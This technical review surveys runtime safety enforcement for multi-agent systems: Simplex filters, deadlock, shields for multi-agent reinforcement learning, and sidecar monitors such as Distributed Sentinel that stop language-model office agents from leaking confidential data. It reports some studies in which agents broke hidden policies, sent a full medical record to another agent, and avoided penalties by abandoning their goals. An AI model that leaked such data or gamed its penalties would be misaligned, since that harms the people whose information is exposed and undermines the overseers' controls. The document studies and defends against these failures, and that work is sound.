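The proof proceeds one time step at a time. If an agent's advanced controller is in control, the decision module has already checked that even the worst actions cannot use up a margin before the next check. If two neighbours are both under baseline control, each satisfies its half of the condition, so the full condition holds. In either case the next state is recoverable, and the same argument applies to the following step. Mehmood and colleagues also assume that all agents run their checks at the same time, though they say that this assumption can be relaxed.

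The hardest condition to guarantee may be that a suitable action exists. Wang and colleagues warn that in a crowd, safety conditions can contradict one another, so that no command satisfies them all. For example, a robot with neighbours closing in from both sides might need to brake and speed up at once. Mehmood and colleagues assume in their proof that the baseline controller has a permitted action to choose.

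They tried the architecture in three simulated case studies:

| Case | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking | 15 robots for 50 seconds, with a minimum distance of 2 units | No violations; the baseline controllers were in charge 2.47% of the time on average |
| Waypoints | 4 robots for 37 seconds, on routes that would make them collide | All robots kept the minimum distance |
| Microgrid | A small electricity network with 4 inverters, for 2 seconds | All voltages stayed within their limits |

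In the flocking case, the advanced controller followed the well-known rules of keeping away from close neighbours, moving towards the group's centre and matching the others' speed. Without the safety architecture, the robots violated the minimum distance several times before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. The architecture made the group safer and also helped it settle sooner, at about 18 seconds.

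The microgrid is a weaker test of shared enforcement because its safety rule limits the voltage at each inverter separately, so no two agents have to share responsibility for meeting a limit. The filter also caused sudden jumps in voltage as control passed between the two controllers. Mehmood and colleagues did not test physical robots, and they describe individual runs rather than many random trials. The case for collision-free operation therefore depends mainly on the proof and its conditions.

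### Deadlock

A filter can enforce its rule by stopping the robot, which protects the robot but may leave its task unfinished. Suppose two robots meet head-on, and each has its destination directly behind the other. They slow to a stop at the minimum distance, while both advanced controllers still command "straight ahead". Each filter blocks any movement that would close the gap and selects the permitted command closest to the original. Standing still is closer to "straight ahead" than a step sideways is, so both robots stay stopped indefinitely at a safe distance.

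This is *deadlock*, which Wang and colleagues identified as a possible failure of their own robots and left as an unsolved problem. Unlike the contradiction that can arise in a crowd, where no command satisfies every condition, a deadlock leaves the robots able to move aside safely, but nothing in their controllers makes them do so.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe deadlock as a balance between the pull towards the robots' goals and the push from the safety conditions. They prove that deadlocked states exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set. The complexity of their analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. According to *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), deadlock preserves safety when the robots are about to lose it. The robots have no spare distance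 left at that point, so relaxing the filters is a poor way to resolve the deadlock.

Proposed remedies for deadlock act at different times. Both of these papers give algorithms that resolve a deadlock after it forms, and prove that the robots then reach their goals without a central controller. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) presents a method meant to prevent deadlock at doorways and intersections, in which robots plan some distance ahead and make small adjustments before they block one another. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when deadlock resolution is needed, so that each robot can switch it on and off as it drives.

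A more recent remedy is negotiation. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to move robots by simulating springs and dampers between them, the people around them and their targets. Each robot monitors these virtual forces to detect stalls, and stalled robots negotiate a way out. In a block-placing task, this cut the probability of robots getting stuck from as much as 61.2% to zero. The robots must communicate to negotiate, whereas Distributed Simplex prevents collisions without messages. Language-model agents can also deadlock, over written rules or competing claims.

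### Robots that share their planned routes

TCAS breaks a tie between two aircraft by comparing their transponder addresses. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) also uses an order of precedence, but the order changes as robots finish their journeys.

The robots move between the cells of a grid. Robots that are close together form a communication group, which can also include distant robots linked by a chain of others between them. Each robot shares with its group the route it intends to take over a fixed number of steps, and doesn't need to know the state of robots outside the group. The method works only for rules that hold for the whole system whenever they hold within every group, such as "no two robots occupy the same cell".

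When two routes clash, the robot with the lowest priority changes its route first. Its enforcer searches a map of places and times, leaving out every cell that a higher-priority robot will occupy at that moment. If the group is still unsafe, the robot with the next-lowest priority does the same.

In one example, a blue robot plans to move three cells to the left and a green robot plans to move three cells down. Both would enter the same cell on their second step. The blue robot has the lower priority, so its enforcer sends it around the green robot on a route of five steps instead of three. The green robot follows its original route, reaches its goal and then drops to the lowest priority.

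This rotation prevents one robot from giving way forever, because every robot eventually gets the highest priority and can then follow its own route unchanged. Each pair of robots works out its order from two flags that record which of them has reached a goal since they last communicated. If a lower-priority robot has no free path, its enforcer can make other robots, except the one with the highest priority, move one cell out of its way. Raju and colleagues simulated a robot in the middle of a three-by-three block of robots. When it reached the highest priority, the robots in its path moved aside and let it out.

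The guarantee of progress is loose. With n robots that share ℓ steps of their routes, a robot may deviate from its plan for up to n²ℓ steps. For 50 robots sharing 10 steps each, that is 25,000 steps. (The paper's introduction says that the bound grows in proportion to the number of robots, but the proof gives its square.)

The method also assumes that a robot can always wait where it is, and that removing any single link between two cells would leave the map connected. A building where one narrow doorway is the only way between two rooms would violate the second assumption. The 2023 work on preventing deadlock was designed for doorways.

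Raju and colleagues compare their approach with a central shield, which engineers compute before the robots start and which must cover every combination of their positions. For 30 robots on a 50-by-50 grid, a central shield would involve about 10²⁸² states, whereas the route search for one robot in their approach used a graph with 450 points. The central method was already impractical for more than four robots on a five-by-five grid.

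Computing new routes while the robots are running takes time, however. On an ordinary computer, computing them for a clash among 50 robots took 1.67 seconds in the best case and a total of 83.5 seconds in the worst case, where all 50 interfered with one another. Such a delay may be acceptable for robots that can stop and wait, but it would be far too long for the flocking robots in Mehmood and colleagues' simulation, whose filters had to decide every tenth of a second.

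### An assembly cell with faulty robot arms

The guarantees for barrier functions assume that robots have accurate position data. If a worn sensor in the braking example reports 4.5 metres of free distance instead of 4, the filter will allow a closing speed of 4.2 m/s when only 4 m/s is safe. The robots may then be unable to stop in time, even though the formula is correct.

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, July 2026) presents a system that detects problems and reduces an agent's freedom in response. Each agent operates in one of five *gears*, or permission levels, which control its individual actions in activities such as observing, planning and executing. Above the gears, four governance states (Stable, Meta, Assisted and Regulated) govern how much autonomy the system has.

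*Intelligence as Managed Autonomy* set out the theory behind these states two months earlier. In this theory, an intelligent agent must be able to detect when its beliefs are becoming unreliable, suspend its reasoning, try to recover and, if that fails, give up control. Simplex takes control away from a program because of a dangerous action, whereas here an agent's growing uncertainty is a sufficient reason.

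For groups, Ramaswamy and Wang add checks that depend on agreement among the agents, separate authority for each agent, and control over how agents come together. They also analyse the stability of the whole group. They derive a guarantee of zero collisions from these parts, but it holds only for robots that meet the assumptions of their model. The proofs for Distributed Simplex and for Wang, Ames and Egerstedt's filters are limited in the same way.

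The system was evaluated in 10,000 randomised runs on an assembly cell with three UR5 robot arms. To keep the faults realistic, their size was based on measurements by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of how robot arms lose positional accuracy. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a version designed for a single agent, and detected them 3.5 times faster.

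These figures measure how well the system detects faults, but they do not establish that the arms will avoid a collision. The baseline also missed nearly every fault, so it is a low standard for comparison. Faster detection still matters for safety, because an arm with a position error can keep moving towards the others until something detects the fault.

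## Shields for learning agents: one for the team or one for each

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. It normally has to collide before it can learn to avoid collisions, but with a shield it tries only safe actions. When several agents learn together, engineers can compute one shield for the whole team or a separate shield for each agent. A team shield preserves the most freedom, but it requires constant communication and soon becomes too large to compute. Separate shields can avoid these problems, but they rule out some safe joint actions.

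An alternative to shielding is to penalise collisions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested increasing penalties on pairs of agents that had to cross small grid maps. Agents that learned independently still collided at times, and higher penalties made them slower to reach their targets. On two of the four maps, some agents avoided the penalty by giving up on their targets.

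### A game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields for a single learning agent. Software computes the shield before training begins:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events one at a time and enters a bad state as soon as they break the rule.
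2. The engineer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. For a rule against collisions, the model might include the distance between two robots but leave out walls and rewards.
3. The software combines the automaton and the model into a game with two players. On each turn the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the game ever enters a bad state.
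4. The software solves the game by finding its *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever.
5. The finished shield allows an action only if it keeps the game inside the winning region.

The software finds the winning region by elimination. It starts with every state that does not yet break the rule. It then removes each state in which the environment can leave the agent with no action that leads to a remaining state. Each removal can leave other states in the same position, so the software repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

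Suppose a cart rolls towards a ledge. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, up to a maximum of 3, and then moves that many cells. It falls when it has no cells left. The first pass removes the states "speed 2, 1 cell left", "speed 3, 1 cell left" and "speed 3, 2 cells left", because even braking takes the cart over the ledge. The second pass removes "speed 3, 3 cells left", because braking there leads to speed 2 with 1 cell left. A third pass removes nothing. The shield therefore stops a cart at speed 2 from accelerating when it has 6 cells left, even though it would still be 3 cells from the ledge after the move.

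The winning region corresponds to the recoverable states in the Simplex architecture. Software finds these states by searching a finite list, whereas barrier functions work with continuous positions and speeds. The shield blocks only actions that would take the system out of this region, and its guarantee holds from the first step of training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses. Researchers also use "shield" for designs that let the agent choose freely and then replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

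With several agents, the team becomes one player and its move is a joint action. If each agent has 5 actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. The number of states grows in the same way.

### Two agents at one doorway

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, June 2026) illustrates the choice between team and separate shields with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and the team does best with (1,0). For example, two robots might share a doorway wide enough for one, where 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait". The first robot has the more urgent delivery, so it should enter while the second waits.

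The set of actions that a shield leaves open to one agent is that agent's *mask*. The outcome depends on how engineers choose the masks:

| Arrangement | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | 0, or 1 if agent 2 plays 0 | 0, or 1 if agent 1 plays 0 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Separate masks, safe whatever the other agent does | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
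| Separate masks, with a promise by agent 2 always to play 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Separate masks with every action that belongs to some safe pair | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | All four, including (1,1) |

A central shield checks both agents' choices together, so it can allow every safe pair. Without that check, an agent can safely play 1 only if the other is certain to play 0. Cautious masks therefore keep both robots waiting at the door indefinitely, a needless restriction like the $50 limits on the purchasing agents. If the second agent promises always to play 0, the first can safely play 1, which restores (1,0). The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which each agent may play 1 because 1 appears in some safe pair, so both can play 1 together. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) illustrates this mistake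 with the same four combinations.

No pair of fixed masks can keep all three safe pairs. To allow (1,0), agent 1's mask must include 1, and to allow (0,1), agent 2's mask must include 1 too, which makes the unsafe pair (1,1) possible. The loss grows with the number of agents. If ten robots share the doorway, a central shield allows 11 joint actions in which everyone waits or exactly one robot enters. Separate masks allow at most two of these. A promise determines which safe actions the team keeps, but it can't keep them all at once. The robots can still take turns if their masks change over time.

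### One shield for the team, or one for each area

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built the first shields for teams of learning agents. Their central shield checks every joint action and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. It also penalises each agent whose action it changed, so that they learn to need fewer corrections. For example, if one agent stays in its cell and its neighbour tries to move there, the shield makes the neighbour stay too and deducts a point from it.

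The central shield needs an immediate connection to every agent, and the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on the four grid maps.

The second design, *factored shielding*, divides the map into areas, each with its own shield. On the grid maps, each area was a block of three by three cells. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield refuses, the agent stays where it is. The software computes each shield to allow for agents that request to leave but have to stay.

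The researchers tested both designs with two agents and a learning method in which agents take account of each other only where conflicts arise. Neither design allowed a collision. These are averages over ten runs, after 1,000 rounds of training:

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
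| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

Agents earned less reward with factored shields than with the central shield on every map, though the difference on ISR was tiny. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that agents lose time when they move from one shield to another.

Factored shields also worked with four agents, too many for a central shield. Over 20,000 rounds of training, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one navigation task and 14,419 times in a second, while shielded agents never collided in either. Despite their collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones in the second task.

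The design relies on a default action that is always safe. Here that action is staying put, but an aircraft in flight has no such action. The researchers also drew the areas by hand. Brorholt and colleagues point out that factoring saves little computation unless very few agents ever interact.

### Splitting a finished shield

Factored shields still have to communicate with the agents and with one another. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes this need by splitting a central shield into one shield per agent before training. The agents then never have to communicate, as long as two conditions hold.

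The first condition, which Melcer and colleagues call *Cartesian*, is that every combination of individually permitted actions is safe. The second, *unambiguous*, is that each agent can work out the shield's next internal state without knowing what the others did. Suppose each agent controls a water valve and can observe the flow through the other valves but not their positions. A valve with no water flowing through it may be closed or open. If the shield's next state depends on which position the valve is in, the agents' separate copies of the shield can't track that state.

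For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add further actions, one agent at a time. It keeps an addition only if all the resulting combinations are safe and unambiguous. At the doorway it might start with (0,0). Adding "enter" for agent 1 creates (1,0), which is safe, so the algorithm keeps it. Adding "enter" for agent 2 would create (0,1) but also (1,1), where both agents enter, so the algorithm rejects it. The first agent ends up with what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way".

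This happens to preserve the best joint action. But the algorithm processes the agents in an arbitrary order that does not depend on reward. If it processed agent 2 first, the second robot would get the right of way and the team would lose (1,0).

On the same four maps, two agents had 25 possible joint actions. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 per state and the split shields allowed 22.07, about 5% fewer. The average covers many states in which the agents are far apart and nearly every joint action is safe. The split shields are more restrictive when the agents are close together, where coordination matters most. Both kinds of shield prevented every collision, and agents did not consistently earn more reward with either.

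In another test, the agents had momentum but could observe only their relative positions. From fixed starting points, agents with split shields earned 82.8 on average, compared with 70.9 for agents with the central shield. A later paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), offers a possible explanation. A central shield may permit an action one moment and block it the next because of something the agent can't observe. A separate shield depends only on the agent's own observations, which may make learning easier.

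Splitting a shield reduces communication, but someone must first compute the central shield. For two agents on the grid maps, the central shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states. The version with momentum had 170,348.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute each agent's shield directly, without building a central one. Their main example is a line of cars that must keep every gap between 0 and 200 metres. Once a second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates. Its shield uses only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

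A car in the middle cannot guarantee its gap to the car ahead on its own. If the car behind hits it, both come to a standstill, and it can no longer control that gap. Its shield therefore depends on a guarantee that the car behind will not hit it. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee without help that it will not hit the car ahead. The shield of the next car forward relies on that guarantee, and so on up the line. The cars exchange no messages on the road, because the engineers fixed the guarantees when they computed the shields.

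This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each component's guarantee assumes that the others keep theirs. Its great advantage here is that it needs far less computation. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200-metre maximum, they computed the shield for one car in 6.5 seconds and reused it throughout a line of ten.

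A second example has ten chemical tanks that feed one another and two consumers. Each agent has nine possible actions, which makes about 3.5 billion joint actions. One tank that supplies a consumer can't buy enough from outside to meet the highest possible demand, so its shield must rely on guarantees that the tanks upstream won't run empty. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

The shielded cars learned to follow one another fairly closely. Their penalty, which grows with the distances between cars, fell to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for cars that chose at random among the permitted actions. The best unshielded cars reached 16,854, but they did so by driving very close together and risking a crash. With the tanks, the shielded agents had a lower penalty than the unshielded ones, 172 against 291.

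Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand, and they call finding suitable ones "an art". The agents must also be ordered so that each relies only on the promises of those before it. Two robots that each promise to keep their distance from the other violate this requirement, because each can keep its promise only if the other does too.

### Promises that depend on one another

Circular guarantees are risky because each may be conditional. Suppose two robots each have a shield that guarantees the robot will keep its distance if the other does. If neither keeps its distance, they can collide without violating either guarantee, because neither condition was met. The two braking filters that each left all the braking to the other robot had the same flaw.

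Adalat and colleagues make circular promises sound by certifying the whole contract at once. They do not prove a series of "if" statements about single agents. Their software combines the model of the environment with one automaton for each promise, which tracks whether the agent has kept it. It then looks for the largest set of states, W, with these properties:

- In every state in W, all agents have kept their promises so far.
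- In every state in W, each agent has a mask with at least one action.
- Every combination of actions from those masks leads to another state in W, whatever the environment does.

The software finds W by elimination, as in the cart example. It certifies the contract if the starting state is in W and the promises together imply the global rule.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The agents start in W, where every promise holds. Any combination of permitted actions leads to another state in W, so every promise holds at every later step. No promise has to be proved from another promise about the same moment, because the software has already checked every combination of actions the masks allow. If even one of those combinations leads to a crash, the pair of conditional promises fails the check.

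Each agent may therefore rely on the others' promises, but only because their masks enforce them. If any agent ignores its mask, the guarantee no longer holds for the whole team. The proof also requires a model that includes every possible outcome, and each agent must be able to work out its own mask from what it observes.

The software assembles a library of certified contracts before training, and the agents then learn which one brings the team the most reward. They train under one contract for several rounds, measure the team's reward and try another. After trying them all, they favour contracts with good recent results, usually adding a bonus for those they have tested less. They switch only between rounds, so a single contract keeps each round safe. A stricter contract can lead to more reward, because agents with fewer options may coordinate more easily.

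Adalat and colleagues prove that if the library includes a contract that allows the team's best safe behaviour, then some combination of contract and learned behaviour achieves it. They do not prove that the agents will find this combination.

### The 2026 tests

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants in six small simulated environments, each with two or three learning agents. Eight variants had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two had contracts. Each variant ran three times for a million steps.

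| Environment | Global rule | Contracts tested | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every gap stays within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | Agents keep one another's reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | No train becomes stuck | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back through the doors until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 |
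| RWARE (a warehouse) | Unloaded robots do not block robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |

The benefit of a promise is clearest in Pressure Plate, where two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to the goal. Without a promise from the other two, the runner could be trapped if they stepped off their plates, so its mask never lets it enter a door. In the certified contract, the two holders promise to stay on their plates until someone reaches the goal, so the runner can pass.

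In three environments (Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE), no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the global rule. In the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents with separate shields, and their results approached those of agents controlled by one central shield. Adalat and colleagues present the rewards only as learning curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly.

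Training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary separate shields, not counting the time to build the library. The search covered only short "always" or "next" promises. In each environment, at most two of the certified contracts were stricter than the global rule, so the tests give little evidence of how well agents would choose among many such contracts.

### Agents that see different things

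The first split shields required all agents to observe the same safety information. Melcer and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2024, so it now matters which agent commits to an action in advance. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one situation and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell the situations apart. If the first agent commits, the second doesn't know whether to match its action. The agent with less information should therefore commit, so that the other can adapt.

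Checking every possible arrangement of commitments takes too long, so Melcer and colleagues translate the problem into a large logical formula and use a SAT solver to search for values that make the formula true. No algorithm can solve the general problem in every case. Their method always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure even when a suitable shield exists.

One test compared separate shields with a central shield for agents that had to keep moving in the dark, each with a flashlight that needed time to recharge. On a six-by-six grid with a recharge time of three steps, agents with separate shields earned a reward of 65.4, or 74.9 if the shields had a memory of the previous step. Agents with a central shield earned 84.7. With a recharge time of six steps, agents with separate shields earned −23.8 without memory and 30.0 with it, compared with 76.9 for those with a central shield.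 Unshielded agents earned 83.5 but broke the safety rule 5.5 times per 100 rounds. Staying safe without communication reduced the agents' reward more when they could see less.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each shield a longer memory. A designer describes safe behaviour as a sequence or loop of permitted states. Software turns this description into a global shield and then derives a local one for each agent. Each local shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has observed so far and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

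In the simplest example, two agents without any sensors have to reach their targets on a small grid. A shield without memory would have to allow the same actions at every step, because the observations never change. The designer instead specifies a safe sequence of three moves, and each shield tracks how far the sequence has advanced. Both agents reach their targets without colliding.

Yang and Yoshida also simulated agents that moved at random among their permitted actions. On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, their less restrictive shield gave these results:

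| Agents | Viewing distance | Collisions | Shield failures | All agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | No shield | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A shield fails when it cannot offer an agent any action that is certain to be safe. The runs in which this happened ended without a collision, but a physical robot would still have to do something at that point. A stricter shield never failed, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and all of them reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs.

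### Why the models stay small

All these guarantees apply to a model, which engineers have to keep small enough to solve by dividing the world into a finite number of states and leaving out whatever seems irrelevant to safety. Separate promises greatly reduce the work in a line of cars, where each shield needs only three quantities, but they help less when many agents affect one another at once. The certification method of Adalat and colleagues still searches the combined states of the environment and all the promises.

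The model must also be accurate. Melcer and colleagues (2022) wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before getting them right, even though the environments were simple grids. If a model leaves out a possible movement, the shield may permit a collision that the proof rules out.

Some researchers are trying to relax these requirements. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that engineers seldom know exactly how an environment will respond to an action. Their method uses samples to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, then computes a shield that is safe for every value in that range. The guarantee holds with high confidence, and the method covers only a single agent. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further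 and learn a shield for cooperating agents without a model or a written rule, provided the agents can observe everything.

Agents that communicate in ordinary language are even harder to model because they can write an unlimited variety of messages. *VACS* (September 2026) presents "text shields" for such agents. A verifier checks each candidate response against formal constraints, and the shield passes on only approved responses. If no response is approved, the shield abstains. The guarantee requires that every agent respects its own shield, that the interfaces between them are compatible and that the agents proceed in synchronised rounds. It covers only what the formal constraints express. To avoid needless restriction, each shield also omits constraints based on values that its agent gives very little weight, so another agent's shield may have to enforce a rule that matters to the whole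 group.

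## Office agents whose rules are held by different departments: Distributed Sentinel

Distributed Sentinel (April 2026) is an enforcement system for office agents, which are language-model agents that handle a company's messages, documents and records. Every agent has a sidecar that intercepts its messages and tool calls. Before an agent sends information out of the company, its sidecar checks whether the departments that supplied the information allow it to be sent. The departments answer yes or no without sharing their records.

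Distributed Sentinel's main example is Project Titan, a secret product. The research and development (R&D) agent reports, "Fixed concurrency bug in Titan authentication module," and the marketing agent drafts an email telling customers about the fix. R&D's records show that a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids mentioning Titan outside the company, but the marketing agent has no access to those records. Both agents follow their local rules, since R&D may send internal messages and marketing may announce bug fixes, but together they reveal the secret.

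The designers call this a *context-fragmented violation*. Each action looks safe to the agent taking it, but together the actions break a company policy, because the facts needed to apply it are scattered among departments. No attacker is involved. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes the same pattern in automated workflows, where every step complies with policy but the workflow as a whole does not.

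### Why the marketing agent cannot check for itself

Imagine two companies. In the first, Titan is secret. In the second, Titan went on sale last month and customers are waiting for the fix. The marketing agent receives the same message, instructions and marketing records in both, so it has no way to tell which company it is in. If it sends the email with probability p in one company, it must do so with probability p in the other:

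- In the first company, it reveals the secret with probability p.
- In the second company, it withholds a useful email with probability 1 − p.

The two error rates always add up to 100%. An agent that always sends the email makes only the first error, and one that never sends it makes only the second. A more capable model can't reduce the total, because the agent lacks a fact it can't work out by reasoning.

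The argument applies fully only when the agent has the same information in both cases. Real messages often contain hints, such as a code name, and a careful model may notice them or ask R&D before sending anything.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested single agents in a similar position. In one case, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files contains pay guidance that only managers and the human resources (HR) department may see, but nothing visible to the agent shows this. Across 60 risky cases, five models broke hidden rules like this one between 90% and 98% of the time. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt, but not facts such as which files they covered, made most of the models more careful and cut the overall violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%.

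### From the bug report to the blocked email

According to *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), running a sidecar on the same host as its agent keeps checks fast and lets a company tailor them to each agent, but every agent needs its own sidecar. A central gateway puts the rules and logs in one place, but it adds delay and can become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) presents a central design, with policy and audit records outside the agents.

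In Distributed Sentinel, each department's sidecar works from a *knowledge graph*, a network of records in which the nodes are things such as projects and documents and the links show how they are related. The graph also holds the department's rules. In the Titan case, the check works as follows:

1. **Finding the source:** A small language model in R&D's sidecar reads the outgoing message and matches it to the node for Titan.
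2. **Attaching a token:** The sidecar attaches a *semantic taint token*, a small signed record of the information's provenance. It contains a reference to the node, the restrictions on it and R&D's signature.
3. **Intercepting the email:** The marketing agent drafts its email, and the marketing sidecar stops it before it leaves.
4. **Simulating the email:** The marketing sidecar makes a temporary copy of its own graph, adds the changes that the email would cause and checks marketing's rules against the result. The email passes.
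5. **Asking R&D:** The marketing sidecar sends R&D's sidecar a question: does the Titan node permit an external audience?
6. **Blocking:** R&D's sidecar answers "False". The marketing sidecar blocks the email and records the violation.

The simulation in step 4 matters most when the danger builds up over several actions. Wu and Gong use the same technique in Sentinel, their enforcer for single agents. In their example, an agent reads a document written for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and then tries to email a summary of both to Tom, an outside partner. Reading either document is harmless. When the agent tries to send the email, Sentinel adds a link from each document to Tom in the temporary copy. The link from the quarterly report breaks a rule, so Sentinel blocks the email and discards the copy, leaving the real records unchanged.

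When several departments have supplied information, the acting agent's sidecar queries each of them, and a single "False" blocks the action. Each department can therefore veto the use of its own information, and no other department can overrule it. An outdated restriction in R&D's records would block the email just as a valid one would. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do when a query gets no answer. It also returns only "allow" or "block", whereas Sentinel can ask the user for clarification when its records are incomplete.

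*Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) describes another design, which doesn't depend on one department's sidecar. A "sticky policy" stays with the data, and several independent nodes re-evaluate it at every new request to share the data.

### Tokens that follow the source

Suppose the marketing agent rewrites the bug report as "We have fixed a login fault in our upcoming security product." A filter that searches for the word "Titan" would pass this email, even though the email reveals to competitors that the product exists. The token stays attached after the rewrite because the sidecars track where the information came from.

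In Wu and Gong's tests, a filter that searched visible text for sums of money and words such as "salary" caught 40% of the violations. Sentinel, which had complete records and tracked sources, caught 88%.

Sidecars also have to check messages between agents, because much of the exposure happens there. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent and then produced a harmless appointment confirmation. In tests of five models from 2024, 68.8% of runs included data the task did not require in messages between agents, compared with 27.2% in final outputs. This standard is strict because it counts unnecessary sharing within the company as a leak.

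Restrictions can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), which tested agents under a bank's policy manual, a coordinating agent could see only its subagents' written reports, not the information they had seen. If a report leaves out a restriction, the coordinator can't apply it. A token avoids this problem because it is passed alongside the text, whether or not the agent mentions the restriction.

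Wording still matters at the start, because R&D's sidecar must recognise that a message concerns Titan before it can attach the right token. The designers tested this step separately on 20 short cases, using GPT-5 mini to identify both the type of data and its destination. It got both right in all five cases with explicit names, five of eight with paraphrases, and five of seven with vague references such as "the report". If the sidecar misses the reference to Titan, marketing receives no token and nothing prompts it to check with R&D.

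### Labels that spread too far

Tracking sources can also restrict harmless work. As published, the algorithm checks every token that the acting agent's sidecar has received. After one message about Titan, the marketing agent could therefore be unable to email customers even about holiday opening hours. The sample code gives each token an expiry date, but the algorithm has no step for removing a token from text that no longer reveals anything.

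Security researchers call this *label creep*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes its end point, "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far a company could contain the problem by arranging its agents well. They simulated thousands of tasks, without a language model, in networks where an agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on. Three changes slowed the spread:

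- **Direct connections:** Data no longer passed through agents that didn't need it.
- **More agents:** Each agent handled less of the task, so a label affected fewer steps.
- **Concentrated risk:** A few agents handled all the sensitive tools.

Direct connections can require much more monitoring, because the number of links can grow with the square of the number of agents. Even in the best arrangement, where agents had exactly the links the task required, labels still spread to harmless steps. Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to remove labels.

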